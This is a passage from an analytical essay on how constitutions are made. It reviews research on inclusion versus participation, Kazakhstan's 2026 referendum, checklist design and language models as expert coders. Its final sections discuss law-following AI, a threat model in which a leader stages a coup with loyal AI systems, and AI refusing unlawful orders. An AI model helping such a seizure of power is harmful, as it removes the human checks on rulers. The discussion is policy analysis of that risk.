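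Those decisions are not always consistent. The 2019 article lists Tunisia in 2014 and Colombia in 1991 as examples of high inclusion with low participation. A year later, Maboudi describes the two processes as both inclusive and participatory. He also classifies the process behind Ecuador's 2008 constitution as both, but later says its public participation was "window-dressing" because President Rafael Correa's alliance won 74 of the 130 assembly seats and could write the text itself.

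Boycotts also make it harder to judge whether inclusion leads to democracy. In Zambia, the main opposition party boycotted the constitutional commission that President Kenneth Kaunda appointed in 1990. Churches then brought together five delegates from each side, who agreed on a text that parliament approved in August 1991. Maboudi marks the debate stage down to "mixed", partly because of the boycott, even though the two sides later reached an agreement. Opponents are also more likely to walk out in countries that are already bitterly divided. If those countries later become less democratic, the division could have caused both the walkout and the decline.

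### A democratic text and a democratic state

Maboudi's own statistical results favour participation over inclusion. They seem to contradict the article he published with Eisenstadt months earlier, but he measured what the constitutions contain instead of how democratic the countries became. He checked each constitution for ten provisions, including freedom of expression, a right to form parties, an independent judiciary and an electoral commission. The average constitution had 5.3 of them.

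In his simplest model, constitutions had about 1.6 more of the ten provisions for each step up in participation, from none to some or from some to broad. Inclusion made no clear difference, except for a weak association with rights and freedoms. The participation result held in both democracies and dictatorships, although only 32 of the constitutions in that comparison came from democracies.

Participation could affect the text without much affecting politics. Drafters facing a referendum have a reason to add popular rights, and a government that does not intend to respect those rights loses little by including them. When Maboudi examined each stage separately, participation in ratification had the strongest association with democratic provisions, followed by the election of the drafters. Public consultation during drafting had no clear association. This fits Elster's idea of a downstream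 constraint better than it fits the idea that citizens themselves put democratic provisions into the text.

A count of provisions is also a poor guide to how a country is governed. On average, the most authoritarian countries adopted constitutions with about five of the ten provisions in Maboudi's index, and the most democratic countries about seven. None of the ten concerns presidential term limits, so a constitution could score well and still make it easier for a president to stay in power. The legal scholar Roberto Gargarella, whom Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer cite, argues that recent participatory processes in Latin America expanded citizens' rights but also strengthened presidents, especially by letting them seek re-election.

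### Agreement between rival elites

In the published version of the working paper, Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021) studied constitutions from 1900 to 2015 and examined whether rival political elites had to agree on them. They counted an agreement as plural only if the elites had distinct bases of social support, so a deal between two factions of the same movement would not qualify. They found that liberal democracy, which requires effective limits on the executive and protection for civil liberties as well as fair elections, tended to improve after plural agreements.

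They argue that a government is tempted to break the rules once it has power. Citizens who took part in writing a constitution may know their rights, but they are often divided and struggle to organise against a violation. An opposition party with seats, money and branches can organise protests, bring court cases and block laws. Parties that negotiated the constitution also had a chance to include the protections they would need after losing an election.

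The same reasoning suggests that the benefit will fade. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer expected plural agreements to have a larger effect in the short term, while the parties to the agreement still have roughly their original strength, and their results support this. Tunisia's 2014 constitution, for example, came from a plural agreement but lost its force after seven years. It would have counted as a success in a study that covered only its first three or five years.

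Schnelle (2026) examined whether governments obey the constitutions they adopt, which is arguably the most useful test. He compared the inclusion of rival parties with direct public participation and found that inclusion was the main reason rights were better implemented, while participation mattered less than expected. He attributes the effect of inclusion to institutions that can check the government, because citizens learn of violations from court rulings or parliamentary inquiries and can organize around them.

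The studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The evidence is stronger for inclusion when researchers measure how governments behave, and for participation when they count provisions in the text. The 2015 article is the main exception, because it links participation to how democratic states became. However, its participation scores include the free election of drafters, which is also a way to achieve inclusion.

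### How little of the text the public writes

Hudson found in *The impact of public participation in constitution making* that public submissions had only a small effect on the text in almost all cases. He thinks the effect depends mostly on the strength of political parties. A disciplined party has its own programme and the votes to pass it, so submissions are unlikely to change much. Independents, like those on Iceland's council, have no such programme and more reason to look elsewhere for ideas.

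Sometimes the important decisions come before the public takes part. In *The Veil of Participation*, Hudson describes how the draft of Afghanistan's constitution was already acceptable to President Hamid Karzai and the United States government when a traditional assembly debated it. The final version then had to stay within limits set by foreign governments, Islamist leaders and other powerful groups.

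Participation might still help by teaching people about their constitution or making them more willing to defend it, but the evidence is mixed. Devra Moehler found that Ugandans who took part in making the 1995 constitution learned more about democracy but also came to distrust their government more. Taking part had less influence on people's view of the constitution's legitimacy than local leaders' opinions of it did.

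*Public participation in constitution building* (Saati 2015) summarises a doctoral thesis on 20 participatory processes. Saati found that democracy improved in some countries and declined in others after the same kind of participation, and that it could improve whether or not participants had any influence on the text. These findings suggest that participation is not the decisive factor, but a study of 20 cases could easily miss a modest average effect.

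### How long constitutions last

*The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the source of the 19-year life expectancy, contains the largest test of whether the way a constitution is made affects how long it lasts. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton studied 935 cases over two centuries and concluded that more participatory processes help constitutions survive. They suggest that people who took part may feel a shared identity and have a greater stake in the constitution.

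Data on who took part in 935 processes would be very hard to collect, so the authors used indirect measures. Eisenstadt and colleagues report that two of these were whether a foreign power occupied the country during drafting and whether the country was becoming more democratic at the time. The second measure makes it much harder to isolate the effect of the process, because countries that are becoming more democratic differ from others in many ways besides how they write their constitutions.

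A constitution can survive without being a success. Fiji's 2013 constitution lasted partly because its amendment rule was almost impossible to satisfy. A dictator's constitution can survive for decades if it never limits the dictator's power.

### Which countries choose inclusive processes

All of these studies face the same basic difficulty because governments choose how to make a constitution. A country that is already moving towards pluralism is more likely to let the opposition take part, and also more likely to be democratic ten years later. Suppose 50 countries are moving towards pluralism and 50 are not, and that 40 of the first group and ten of the second choose an inclusive process. Suppose also that the process has no effect, and that democracy improves in 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. Democracy will then improve in 34 of the 50 countries with inclusive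 processes and 16 of the 50 without them.

Eisenstadt and colleagues tried several ways to account for how democratic countries already were. They adjusted for each country's democracy score in the three years before adoption. They also noted that only 40 percent of the countries with the most participatory processes had a positive Polity score beforehand, compared with 80 percent afterwards, so these were not simply established democracies. But a country with a low score may already have begun to democratize. Greece, which they present as an example of what an open process can do, gained 12.6 points around its 1975 constitution. Its military regime had collapsed in July 1974 and Greeks had voted freely that November, so much of the gain came before the constitution existed.

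The paper also cites a finding from Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton that countries replaced their constitutions within a year of only 19 percent of transitions to democracy. The relevant figure is the share of open processes that took place during a transition, but this finding gives the share of transitions that quickly produced a new constitution, so it is less reassuring than it seems. Benin, Greece, South Africa and Tunisia all made their constitutions during or soon after a transition.

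They also used a Heckman selection model to correct for differences between countries that adopt a new constitution and countries that do not, and found no significant bias from those differences. The model does not address why some adopting countries choose an open process and others a closed one.

Their most ambitious test used general strikes as an instrument, meaning something that affects the process but can affect later democracy only through it. Countries with more strikes in the three years before adoption had more participatory processes, and the estimates based on strikes were similar to the original ones. But a general strike can also bring down a government, win freedoms for unions or split the army. Any of these could make a country more democratic regardless of how it wrote its constitution, so the test probably does not remove the problem.

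The 2019 comparison by Eisenstadt and Maboudi helps show whether inclusion or participation is more closely tied to later democracy, but the direction a country was already moving in could still explain both. In his own article, Maboudi adjusted for the previous constitution's provisions and for any jump of five or more Polity points in the preceding three years. The adjustment for jumps handles cases like Greece better than an average does. He acknowledges that his estimates are likely still biased but argues that the bias is probably small.

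Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer used difference-in-differences, a stronger method that compares changes instead of levels. Suppose liberal democracy, scored from 0 to 100, rises from 50 to 62 in countries with plural agreements and from 45 to 50 in the rest. The estimated effect is 12 minus 5, or seven points. Lasting differences between the groups, such as geography or colonial history, don't affect the estimate because they affect the scores before and after. The 2018 version also included only constitutions adopted or implemented under democracy, which avoids comparing democratic bargains with decrees by secure dictators.

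This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agreements. If the first group was already gaining a point a year and the second was not, the trend alone could explain the seven points. The *Online Appendix to “Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy”* describes an analysis period that starts up to ten years before constitution-making began, which is long enough to reveal such a steady trend. The earlier years are less useful for ruling out a sudden change, such as a split in the ruling party, that leads to both a plural agreement and a freer country.

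Schnelle used weighting to make the groups of countries he compared more alike. His first method estimates how likely each country was to choose a given process, based on its known characteristics, and gives more weight to countries that made an unlikely choice. His second, entropy balancing, adjusts the weights until the groups have matching averages on those characteristics. Both methods work well for things researchers can measure, such as income or past democracy, but they cannot adjust for a president's private willingness to give up power unless it shows up in something measurable.

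Some governments consult the public to strengthen their own position. Martin (2025), in *Elite Fractures, Public Capture*, examined 300 constitutions from 1974 to 2021 and found that 121 of the processes formally requested public input. In democracies, consultation was more common where one faction had a majority or where newcomers had taken power and wanted to legitimise a break with the past. In autocracies, it was more common where the ruling coalition depended on its performance for support and had a well-organised party.

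Some of the largest public consultations on constitutions took place under governments that had no intention of sharing power. Martin describes some 1.5 million meetings to discuss the Soviet constitution of 1977. In Eritrea in the 1990s, about 158,000 people attended debates before drafting and more than 400,000 discussed the draft, yet the country became one of the world's most repressive dictatorships. If dominant factions are especially likely to consult the public, the weak results for participation may partly reflect which governments use it. Consultation by a government that also had to bargain with its rivals might do more good than the average result suggests.

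The selection problem is probably worse for inclusion than for participation. Rivals have to agree on a constitution when neither can impose one, and a country where power is already divided has some protection against a dominant president. An outside adviser who persuades a dominant party to give its opponents a third of the seats has not given them the supporters, money or allies in other institutions that made plural agreements effective elsewhere. The selection problem matters much less for predicting whether a government will respect its new constitution, because an inclusive process can be a useful sign of divided power even if it did nothing to create it.

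## Turning the standards into criteria that can be checked

An inclusive process can be a sign of divided power only if outsiders can tell that it was inclusive. Even specialists find this hard to judge, as the inconsistent coding of Tunisia's 2014 constitution showed. A criterion is checkable if independent assessors with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict. "The final text appeared at least two weeks before the vote" comes close to meeting this test, but "the process was inclusive" does not unless it specifies which groups had to take part and what they had to be able to do.

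### Facts, legal judgements and overall assessments

The procedural standards fall into three classes, by how an assessor applies them. Some concern facts on the public record, such as dates, vote counts and thresholds, which anyone with the official documents can check. Others raise legal questions, such as whether the constitution authorised the vote, which require interpreting written rules. The rest call for an overall assessment, such as whether the debate was free, which requires weighing many kinds of evidence.

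| Class | Example | Evidence | Likely disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Four weeks passed between the call and the vote | The decree and the official gazette | Which version of the text was final |
| Fact | Seats in the assembly roughly matched votes | Official election results | How large a gap is acceptable |
| Fact | Voters approved the text | Certified totals | Whether officials counted honestly |
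| Legal judgement | The old constitution allowed the replacement | The constitution and court rulings | Whether a rule on amendments covers a whole new text |
| Legal judgement | The law gave both campaigns equal rights | Referendum, election and media laws | Whether general election rules fill the gaps |
| Overall assessment | Opponents could influence the text | Successive drafts, minutes and interviews | Whether those who walked out had wanted a deal |
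| Overall assessment | The debate was free | Media monitoring, prosecutions and journalists' accounts | How far people censored themselves |

A single standard can involve facts, legal judgements and overall assessments. To apply a supermajority rule, for example, an assessor has to count the yes votes, decide whether the law counts absent members towards the threshold, and judge whether members could vote without fear. Splitting a standard up like this makes it easier to see what two assessors disagree about. But the parts that are easiest to check often matter least, so an assessor who kept only the undisputed parts would record the date of the decree but leave out the arrests.

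The Venice Commission has long experience with checklists. In December 2025 it adopted *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist*, which covers the rule of law in general rather than constitution-making. It consists largely of questions, such as whether a country has clear rules for settling conflicts between laws. The Commission wants governments, parliaments, international organisations and civic groups to be able to use it for objective and equal assessments. But paragraph 15 describes the benchmarks as a "holistic guide" rather than "a set of mandatory requirements applicable in every respect in all circumstances", which implies that assessors cannot decide whether a country passes by adding up the answers.

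The Commission also says that the list is neither exhaustive nor final, and that it focuses on legal safeguards, which need a supportive political culture to work. This caution is sensible for a document that courts and the European Union use as a reference, but it is less helpful to someone who must quickly decide which of two constitutions to apply.

### Kazakhstan's new constitution

Kazakhstan's 2026 constitution is a good test because the process looks quite different depending on which class of criteria an assessor starts with. In September 2025 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed abolishing the upper house of parliament, with a referendum in 2027. Two months later he announced that the changes would amount to a new constitution. In January 2026 he created a 130-member drafting commission that included officials, judges, members of parliament and people from selected civic groups.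 On 11 February he called a referendum for 15 March. A week later, ODIHR sent two officials to assess the preparations (ODIHR 2026).

The public record is mostly favourable. The vote took place 32 days after the president called it, which meets the Revised Code's minimum of four weeks. The final text appeared on 12 February, so voters had it for 31 days, longer than Tunisians had in 2022. The ballot question was whether voters accepted the new constitution, with no mention of benefits.

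Official turnout was 73.1 percent, according to International IDEA's *Kazakhstan* (2026). Yes votes made up 87.15 percent of all ballots cast, including invalid ones. That is about 88.6 percent of valid votes and 64 percent of registered voters, so the constitution would have passed even with a 50 percent approval quorum.

Simple facts still need checking, although none of the discrepancies below would change a verdict. IFES (2026), an American organisation that keeps an election database, lists the no vote as 12.85 percent, which is 100 minus the yes percentage, but the 898,099 no votes it records were only 9.8 percent of the ballots. Its total for valid votes is also 127,868 higher than the yes and no votes combined, with no explanation. ODIHR dates the commission's creation to 21 January but the decree establishing it to 26 January, and gives both 30 and 31 January for the first draft,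 so the drafting took between four and ten days. CEVRO, a Czech institute, says the commission delivered its final draft on 11 February, the day the president called the vote, while ODIHR says it finished a day later.

A more serious doubt is whether officials reported the numbers honestly. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that, at the parliamentary election that followed in August, observers saw marked differences between the official turnout and the number of people they watched vote. Observers also gave negative assessments of more than a third of the counts they attended. These findings are a good reason not to treat an official total as a fact merely because it is precise, though they do not prove that the March figures were false.

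The legal basis is disputed. Article 91 of the old constitution allowed "amendments and additions" by referendum or by parliament, but did not mention replacing the constitution. Members of the drafting commission told ODIHR that their changes affected more than 84 percent of the text, and that a 2016 statute requires a new version of any legal act when changes exceed half. But that statute does not cover the procedure for adopting or amending the constitution. The government could still argue that the changes were an amendment, however large, and that voters approved it by a method the constitution allowed. The Constitutional Court was the obvious body to settle the question, but its president had chaired the drafting commission.

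Kazakhstan does worst on the overall assessments. Nobody elected the drafters, and people whom ODIHR interviewed later that year said the country had no genuine registered opposition party. The commission reported reviewing more than 10,000 public proposals and streamed its meetings online. Critics replied that it never published the proposals or debated them openly, and that it used the meetings to announce texts written in advance.

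The referendum law did not guarantee the two sides equal opportunities to campaign and had no rules on campaign finance. The electoral commission said explaining the new constitution was not its job. That task went to the coalition of five parties and more than 300 associations that was campaigning for a yes vote, although the Revised Code requires an impartial body to provide balanced information. In February no party or organisation was openly calling for a no vote.

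People had reason to be careful. The interior ministry warned of a "harsh response" to disinformation about the draft. The authorities fined a journalist who had asked on social media whether people would take part in the referendum and received six answers. The electoral commission refused to let a polling group survey opinion on the reform because the group had foreign funding. Under Kazakh law the referendum was valid only if more than half of registered voters took part, so staying at home was a rational way to oppose the text. ODIHR (2026) reports that the man who started a campaign called "Smart Referendum Boycott" received a four-year prison sentence.

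### Observers who reached opposite conclusions

ODIHR would have recommended a full observation mission, with observers in the country for weeks and many more on polling day, but there was too little time to send one. It instead sent seven experts, who arrived on 2 March and did not plan to observe the voting or counting systematically (ODIHR, *Kazakhstan, Referendum, 15 March 2026*, 2026). ODIHR promised a final report some months later but does not appear to have published it by early December. Its final report on Kazakhstan's previous constitutional referendum, held on 5 June 2022, is dated 5 October (ODIHR, 2022). Anyone who needed an assessment in the spring of 2026 had to rely mainly on one written before the vote.

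The August election shows that lack of time was the obstacle. Kazakhstan let ODIHR's assessors in before calling that election and then gave 53 days' notice, and ODIHR deployed a full mission. The Code's four-week minimum therefore seems too short for serious observation. A better criterion would be whether the government gave enough notice for independent observers to follow the campaign as well as polling day.

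Four other groups of observers approved of the referendum. The parliamentary assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, sent 58 observers, who found that citizens and associations had equal opportunities to campaign, according to IPA CIS (2026). Observers from the assembly of Turkic states visited 115 polling stations and said that voters had received all the necessary information, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *TURKPA* (2026). The CSTO Parliamentary Assembly, which belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, sent observers to 11 polling stations and found that the vote met international standards. Observers from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China and Russia, called it free and legitimate, according to Interfax (2026).

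It is more useful to ask what each group could have seen than to count verdicts, which would favour these four groups. Observers who visit polling stations can establish whether the stations opened on time and whether people voted in private, but not whether voters had heard the case against the draft. Kazakhstan is a member of all four organisations, which may have made their observers reluctant to criticise it, but it is also a member of the OSCE.

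The claims about equal campaigning can also be compared with the law. The referendum law gave every citizen and association the right to express an opinion, which may be all the CIS observers meant by equal opportunities. ODIHR wanted guarantees that opponents could reach voters, such as access to airtime, and found none. So the two groups partly agreed on the facts but applied different standards. A criterion that specified access to airtime would have removed that part of the disagreement, although the observers might still have disagreed about whether people were afraid to use their rights.

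### Three ways to combine criteria

The strictest way to combine the criteria into a single verdict is to require a process to pass every one. This prevents a government from making up for jailed opponents with well-run polling stations, but it also makes an assessor more likely to fail a sound process by mistake. If there are ten independent checks and each gives the right answer 95 percent of the time, a process that meets all ten criteria still has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95^10).

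The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but often they aren't. A government that hides evidence may mislead an assessor about party bans, media freedom and the vote count together. In the extreme case, where all ten checks are right or wrong together, a good process would pass 95 percent of the time, but a thoroughly bad one would have a 5 percent chance of passing every check. That would almost never happen if errors were independent.

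Requiring a process to meet every criterion also means that a minor fault is enough to fail it. Iceland's 2010 election would fail because of its barcoded ballots and cardboard voting dividers. South Africa's 1996 constitution raises a different problem, because there was no referendum to assess and the Revised Code does not require one. Skipping the referendum criteria in such cases is fairer than counting them as failed, but it gives a government that expects to do badly on them a reason not to hold a referendum.

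A weighted score is much easier to pass. If a process needs to pass only eight of the same ten checks, a good process succeeds about 99 percent of the time, but a process that truly fails one criterion also succeeds about 93 percent of the time, even if that criterion is the opposition's freedom to campaign. The result also depends on the weights, which have no agreed basis, and on how many questions cover each subject. With 14 questions about polling stations and six about political freedom, a country with good polling stations and no political freedom would score 70 percent.

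V-Dem's electoral democracy index averages the weighted mean of five components with their product, which is zero if any component is zero. Suppose, with equal weights for simplicity, that a country scores 0.9 on four components and zero on freedom of expression. Its mean is 0.72 and its product is zero, so its index is 0.36. A country that scored 0.72 on all five would get about 0.46. The formula penalizes a complete failure on one component while still counting the others, but the index is hard to interpret unless the component scores appear beside it.

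A third approach is to set a few essential conditions and fail any process that misses one, whatever its other strengths. The conditions might be that opponents could compete for a place among the drafters, that people could campaign against the text without punishment, and that the government did not control the body counting the votes. If three independent checks are each 95 percent accurate, a process that meets all three conditions will pass about 86 percent of the time. However, the most important conditions often require overall judgments, on which assessors are least reliable. If each check is only 80 percent accurate, the pass rate falls to 51 percent. It would rise to about 72 percent if three independent assessors decided each condition by majority vote.

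Kazakhstan would fail under the strictest rule and under the essential conditions, but it could pass under a weighted score that gave enough weight to dates, wording and polling arrangements. Essential conditions seem the best basis for a verdict, provided the assessor publishes the other results separately instead of merging them into a score. Readers could then distinguish Iceland's problems with polling booths from Kazakhstan's political ones. How strict the conditions should be depends on whether rejecting a sound constitution or accepting an imposed one would do more harm, and the answer may differ between a court and a foreign ministry.

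### How far expert coders agree

The accuracy rates above are invented, but there is some evidence about how often real assessors agree. Most of it comes from V-Dem, where about six experts on average answer each question about a country. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) reports how much they disagreed on 54 questions for 2023. The standard deviation of the experts' answers averaged about 0.25 for Switzerland and Denmark and about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. If one expert out of six were always one level away from the others, the figure would be about 0.4. If six experts answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, it would be about 1.2, and averaging their answers would hide a serious dispute.

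Experts disagreed more about poorer and less democratic countries. This is a problem for anyone judging new constitutions, because the hardest cases tend to come from such countries. V-Dem estimates how harshly each expert grades by comparing experts who rate several countries and by asking experts to rate hypothetical ones. An assessor of constitutional processes could also publish a margin of uncertainty, as V-Dem does, and report, for example, that media freedom was probably inadequate.

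The Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of what national constitutions contain, has an easier task because its coders answer questions about a written text. In *On the Interpretability of Law* (2013), James Melton, Zachary Elkins and colleagues used disagreements between these coders to measure how clear constitutions are. They found that features of the text affected clarity more than its era, language or culture did. Careful drafting could similarly make a procedural criterion easier to apply, but people who agree on what "free debate" means can still disagree about whether Kazakhstan had it.

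Even answers to factual questions can be wrong. The 2015 study by Eisenstadt and colleagues, for example, contained mistakes about referendums in Morocco and Burma. A second coder with access to the official results would probably have caught these mistakes, but would find it harder to resolve a dispute about Rwanda's media.

### Language models as coders

Language models could apply the same criteria to hundreds of cases at little cost, and two recent studies tested them on V-Dem's questions. Weidmann and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 the name of a country, a year and the exact question wording that the experts see. The average correlation with the published ratings was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama-3.1. Correlation measures only whether the ratings rise and fall together, and the models' ratings differed from the experts' in level. GPT-4o rated about 80 percent of countries as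 less democratic than the experts did, while Llama-3.1 rated 97 percent as more democratic.

Both models came close to the experts only where the experts agreed with each other, so they were least useful where another opinion would have been most valuable. Averaging the two models reduced the mean difference from the experts to about 0.1, because one was too pessimistic and the other too optimistic. If both had been too pessimistic, their errors would have reinforced each other. An assessor who does not already know each model's bias cannot tell whether the errors will offset or reinforce each other.

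These models are now old. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe 2026) repeated the test with three newer ones: GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and JEV, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. JEV agreed with the experts more closely than the two earlier models or the other two new ones. Luna is a mid-tier model, so the study does not show how well the strongest systems would do. The newer models' training data may also have included V-Dem's ratings for 2023. The earlier study ruled this out by using ratings published after its models' training data ended. A model given only a country's name may also be repeating the country's general reputation, which would be a serious weakness in judging a newly adopted constitution.

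Overconfidence is another problem. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked models which of two European parties was further to the right, 74 percent of Luna's probabilities were below 1 percent or above 99 percent, compared with 16 percent of Qwen's. If nearly all of a model's probabilities are this extreme, users can't tell from them which cases are disputed.

In both V-Dem tests, models had to answer from memory, but someone assessing a referendum could give them the decree, the laws and the observers' reports. Models seem to do better when they have something to read. When asked whether tweets were about content moderation, Luna agreed with two trained research assistants on 91.1 percent of a set from 2021 and 84.2 percent of a set from 2023. These figures exclude tweets on which the assistants disagreed, about 6 percent of the first set and 14 percent of the second. Deciding what a tweet is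 about is also far easier than deciding whether a country's voters were free. For now, the evidence supports using models to check dates and vote totals or to compare successive drafts, with people reviewing any overall assessment.

### Governments that know the list

Once criteria are published, governments know what to imitate. In *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013), Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of constitutional law at Princeton, argued that Hungary's government had assembled its constitutional system from rules that each existed in some respectable democracy but together entrenched the ruling party. Every part of such a system can pass a checklist that is applied one rule at a time. Scheppele was writing about the content of constitutions, but the same problem can arise with procedures.

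Kazakhstan's August election shows why a criterion about equal treatment means little without another about who was able to compete. ODIHR found that the contesting parties had equal conditions for campaigning and trusted the election administration, which satisfied two common criteria. But all seven parties supported the president's policies. A government that decides which parties may register can treat the registered ones equally at little risk to itself.

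Governments can also wait until assessors have finished before weakening a safeguard. The constitution that Kazakhs approved in March kept the president's limit of one seven-year term. On 7 July the Constitutional Court ruled that terms served under the old constitution did not count, and ODIHR's *Interim Report* (2026) notes that Tokayev may therefore run again. Someone who checked the text on polling day would have recorded the term limit as intact. Assessors could return to a case after a year or two, but courts and officials need to know sooner which constitution applies. One compromise is to give a provisional verdict and list the events that would reopen it, such as a ruling that resets term limits.

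Preventing people from collecting evidence is even simpler. In Kazakhstan, the authorities refused an independent opinion poll and called the vote with too little notice for a full observation mission. If assessors treat missing evidence as neutral, governments benefit from blocking its collection. Assessors should count missing evidence against a government that caused the gap deliberately, but not against a poor country that has no polling firms. Models that answer from memory are vulnerable to a related tactic, in which a government publishes a lot of favourable material about its referendum, including statements from friendly observers.

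It is better to publish criteria that are hard to fake than to keep the criteria secret. Secrecy would make the criteria harder to game, but honest governments would not know what was expected of them, and assessors could change the rules to suit a result. Sign-language interpretation and online voter lists help voters, but they carry almost no political risk for a government, so they reveal little about its intentions. Giving the no campaign half an hour of prime-time television reveals more, because it is risky mainly for a government that would not accept defeat. A government could still fake this by choosing who speaks for the no side, so the criterion should require that opponents select their own speakers.

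## Whether AI systems should recognise a constitution by these criteria

Several proposals for safe AI assume that a system can tell a lawful order from an unlawful one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaced enough of them with AI systems loyal to one person could seize power without persuading anybody. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that no government AI system serve partisan interests.

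*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the legal case for AI systems that refuse to break the law. It gives the example of a prisoner who goes blind because the warden secretly withholds medicine. In the United States the prisoner can sue a human warden, but if the warden were an AI, there might be nobody to sue, so the paper favours systems that would refuse to withhold the medicine. It prefers law to values chosen by a developer, partly because people widely agree on the sources of law, including the constitution. When the replacement of a constitution is disputed, people no longer have that agreement.

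*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider field of research into using law to guide AI. According to the paper, one advantage is that existing lawmaking keeps the rules up to date "automatically". This works for an amendment made under the constitution's own procedure, but it helps much less when the constitution has no procedure for its replacement or when two bodies both claim to be the legislature.

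AI developers have also begun to write about legitimate power. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to train them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage instructing Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. In the January 2026 version, the questions for judging legitimacy include whether people acted openly, whether they gained power through a process widely recognised as fair, and whether others can still check that power. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, requires the company's models to comply with applicable law. The late 2025 version also rules out using them to erode civic participation.

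None of these documents contains a rule for deciding which constitution is in force after one replaces another. The closest is a passage from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast, that O'Keefe and colleagues quote in a footnote. *AI 2027* suggests that in a constitutional crisis, military AI could follow its best interpretation of the law, or could take no part and leave the crisis to human soldiers.

Procedural standards are an obvious candidate for the missing rule. The argument for using them has four premises:

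1. An AI system built to follow the law needs a rule for deciding which constitution is in force.
2. Procedural standards track legitimacy well enough to serve as that rule.
3. An AI system can apply the standards reliably.
4. Having it do so is better than the alternatives.

### Whether a law-following system needs a rule

Most government work does not depend on which constitution is in force. New constitutions usually keep existing statutes until the legislature changes them, so an AI system that pays pensions would apply the same pension law before and after. A system could often avoid deciding which constitution is in force by checking that an order is lawful under both. But the two are likely to differ over who holds office, for how long, and what officeholders may do in an emergency. A usurper most needs help carrying out orders that depend on those differences.

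A developer could instead tell the system to obey whoever holds the ministry's passwords. This would still be a choice about whom to recognise. Whoever seizes the building will probably get the passwords too, so the system would end up recognising whichever side had effective control.

Refusing to act for either side in a crisis makes more sense for AI systems that control weapons than for those that do administrative work. If armed drones obey neither side, people have to settle the dispute themselves. But nurses and pensioners go without money if a payments system stops, and the side with more cash gains an advantage. Even the drones' neutrality could favour one side, since an elected government facing a mutiny may need them more than the mutineers do.

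The work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives a deeper reason why an AI system cannot simply wait for others to decide. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that every legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", the test that its officials actually use to identify valid law. This rule exists because officials follow it, not because a higher law makes it valid. If AI systems did most of the officials' work, their behaviour would become a large part of the practice that Hart described. A system designed to apply whichever constitution the rest of the government was applying would then be waiting largely for copies of itself to decide.

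A government that relies heavily on AI therefore needs a rule, but only for orders that are lawful under one constitution and unlawful under the other.

### Constitutions made under occupation

Japan's constitution is the best-known example of a bad process with a widely accepted result. The staff of General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the Allied occupation, drafted it in English in about a week in February 1946. Censors kept newspapers from reporting who had written it, and a purge had barred many politicians from public office. There was no referendum. Yet Japan has kept the constitution without amendment since it took effect on 3 May 1947.

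The formal record looks much better. The Japanese government introduced the text as an amendment to the 1889 constitution, which preserved legal continuity. Women voted for the first time in that April's election to the lower house, which approved the text in August by 421 votes to eight. Members also made real changes, such as adding a right to a minimum standard of living. An assessor who looked only at recorded facts might pass Japan on continuity, the election of the assembly and the size of the majority. The process would clearly fail on free media, and the Japanese probably could not have refused the text altogether.

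West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 is a less extreme case. The state legislatures chose its 65 drafters, who included two Communists. The drafters bargained with the occupying powers and won some of the arguments. Ten of the 11 state legislatures then approved the text. Bavaria's voted against it but accepted that it would be bound if enough of the others agreed. The occupiers also had to approve the text, and voters had no direct say. East Germany joined in 1990 under the Basic Law rather than making a new constitution with the West, which suggests that acceptance was very strong by then.

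A system that has to decide on the first day cannot rely on later acceptance. But rejecting Japan's new constitution would have meant applying the old one, which an emperor had granted without the involvement of any elected body and which made him sovereign. An assessor should therefore compare how the old and new constitutions were made, which would also help the Philadelphia Convention's case. The drawback is that almost any ruler can find fault with an old constitution. Nicolás Maduro, for example, could have pointed out that one movement had dominated the assembly that wrote Venezuela's constitution in 1999.

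### A fair process with an oppressive result

The opposite error is to accept a terrible constitution because its process was sound. Suppose voters elect an assembly by proportional representation, every party takes part, and the media report both sides. The assembly then adopts a constitution that strips citizenship from a religious minority making up 5 percent of the population. If 80 percent of voters approved the text, it would meet every procedural standard.

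Kolt and colleagues think a well-designed system should clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They suggest international human rights law as one possible limit on what it will do. They are less sure about ordinary injustices, such as a tax law that mainly harms a group with little political power. A system that chose which laws to obey could erode the rule of law it was meant to protect.

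An AI system could recognise a constitution without obeying everything it requires. Hart thought that a law could be valid and still too wicked to obey. Similarly, a system could accept that the new constitution is in force and use it to identify the lawful government, but refuse to deport anyone. The procedural standards would then help the system decide whether to recognise a constitution, but would not commit it to unconditional obedience.

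The standards' origin is another weakness. The Venice Commission is a Council of Europe body, and most of the world's people live in countries that have never endorsed its Revised Code. When the Commission criticised Tunisia's plans for a referendum in 2022, President Kais Saied called this interference and threatened to withdraw Tunisia from the Commission. Many Tunisians who opposed Saied might also object if an American company's software decided which constitution their country had.

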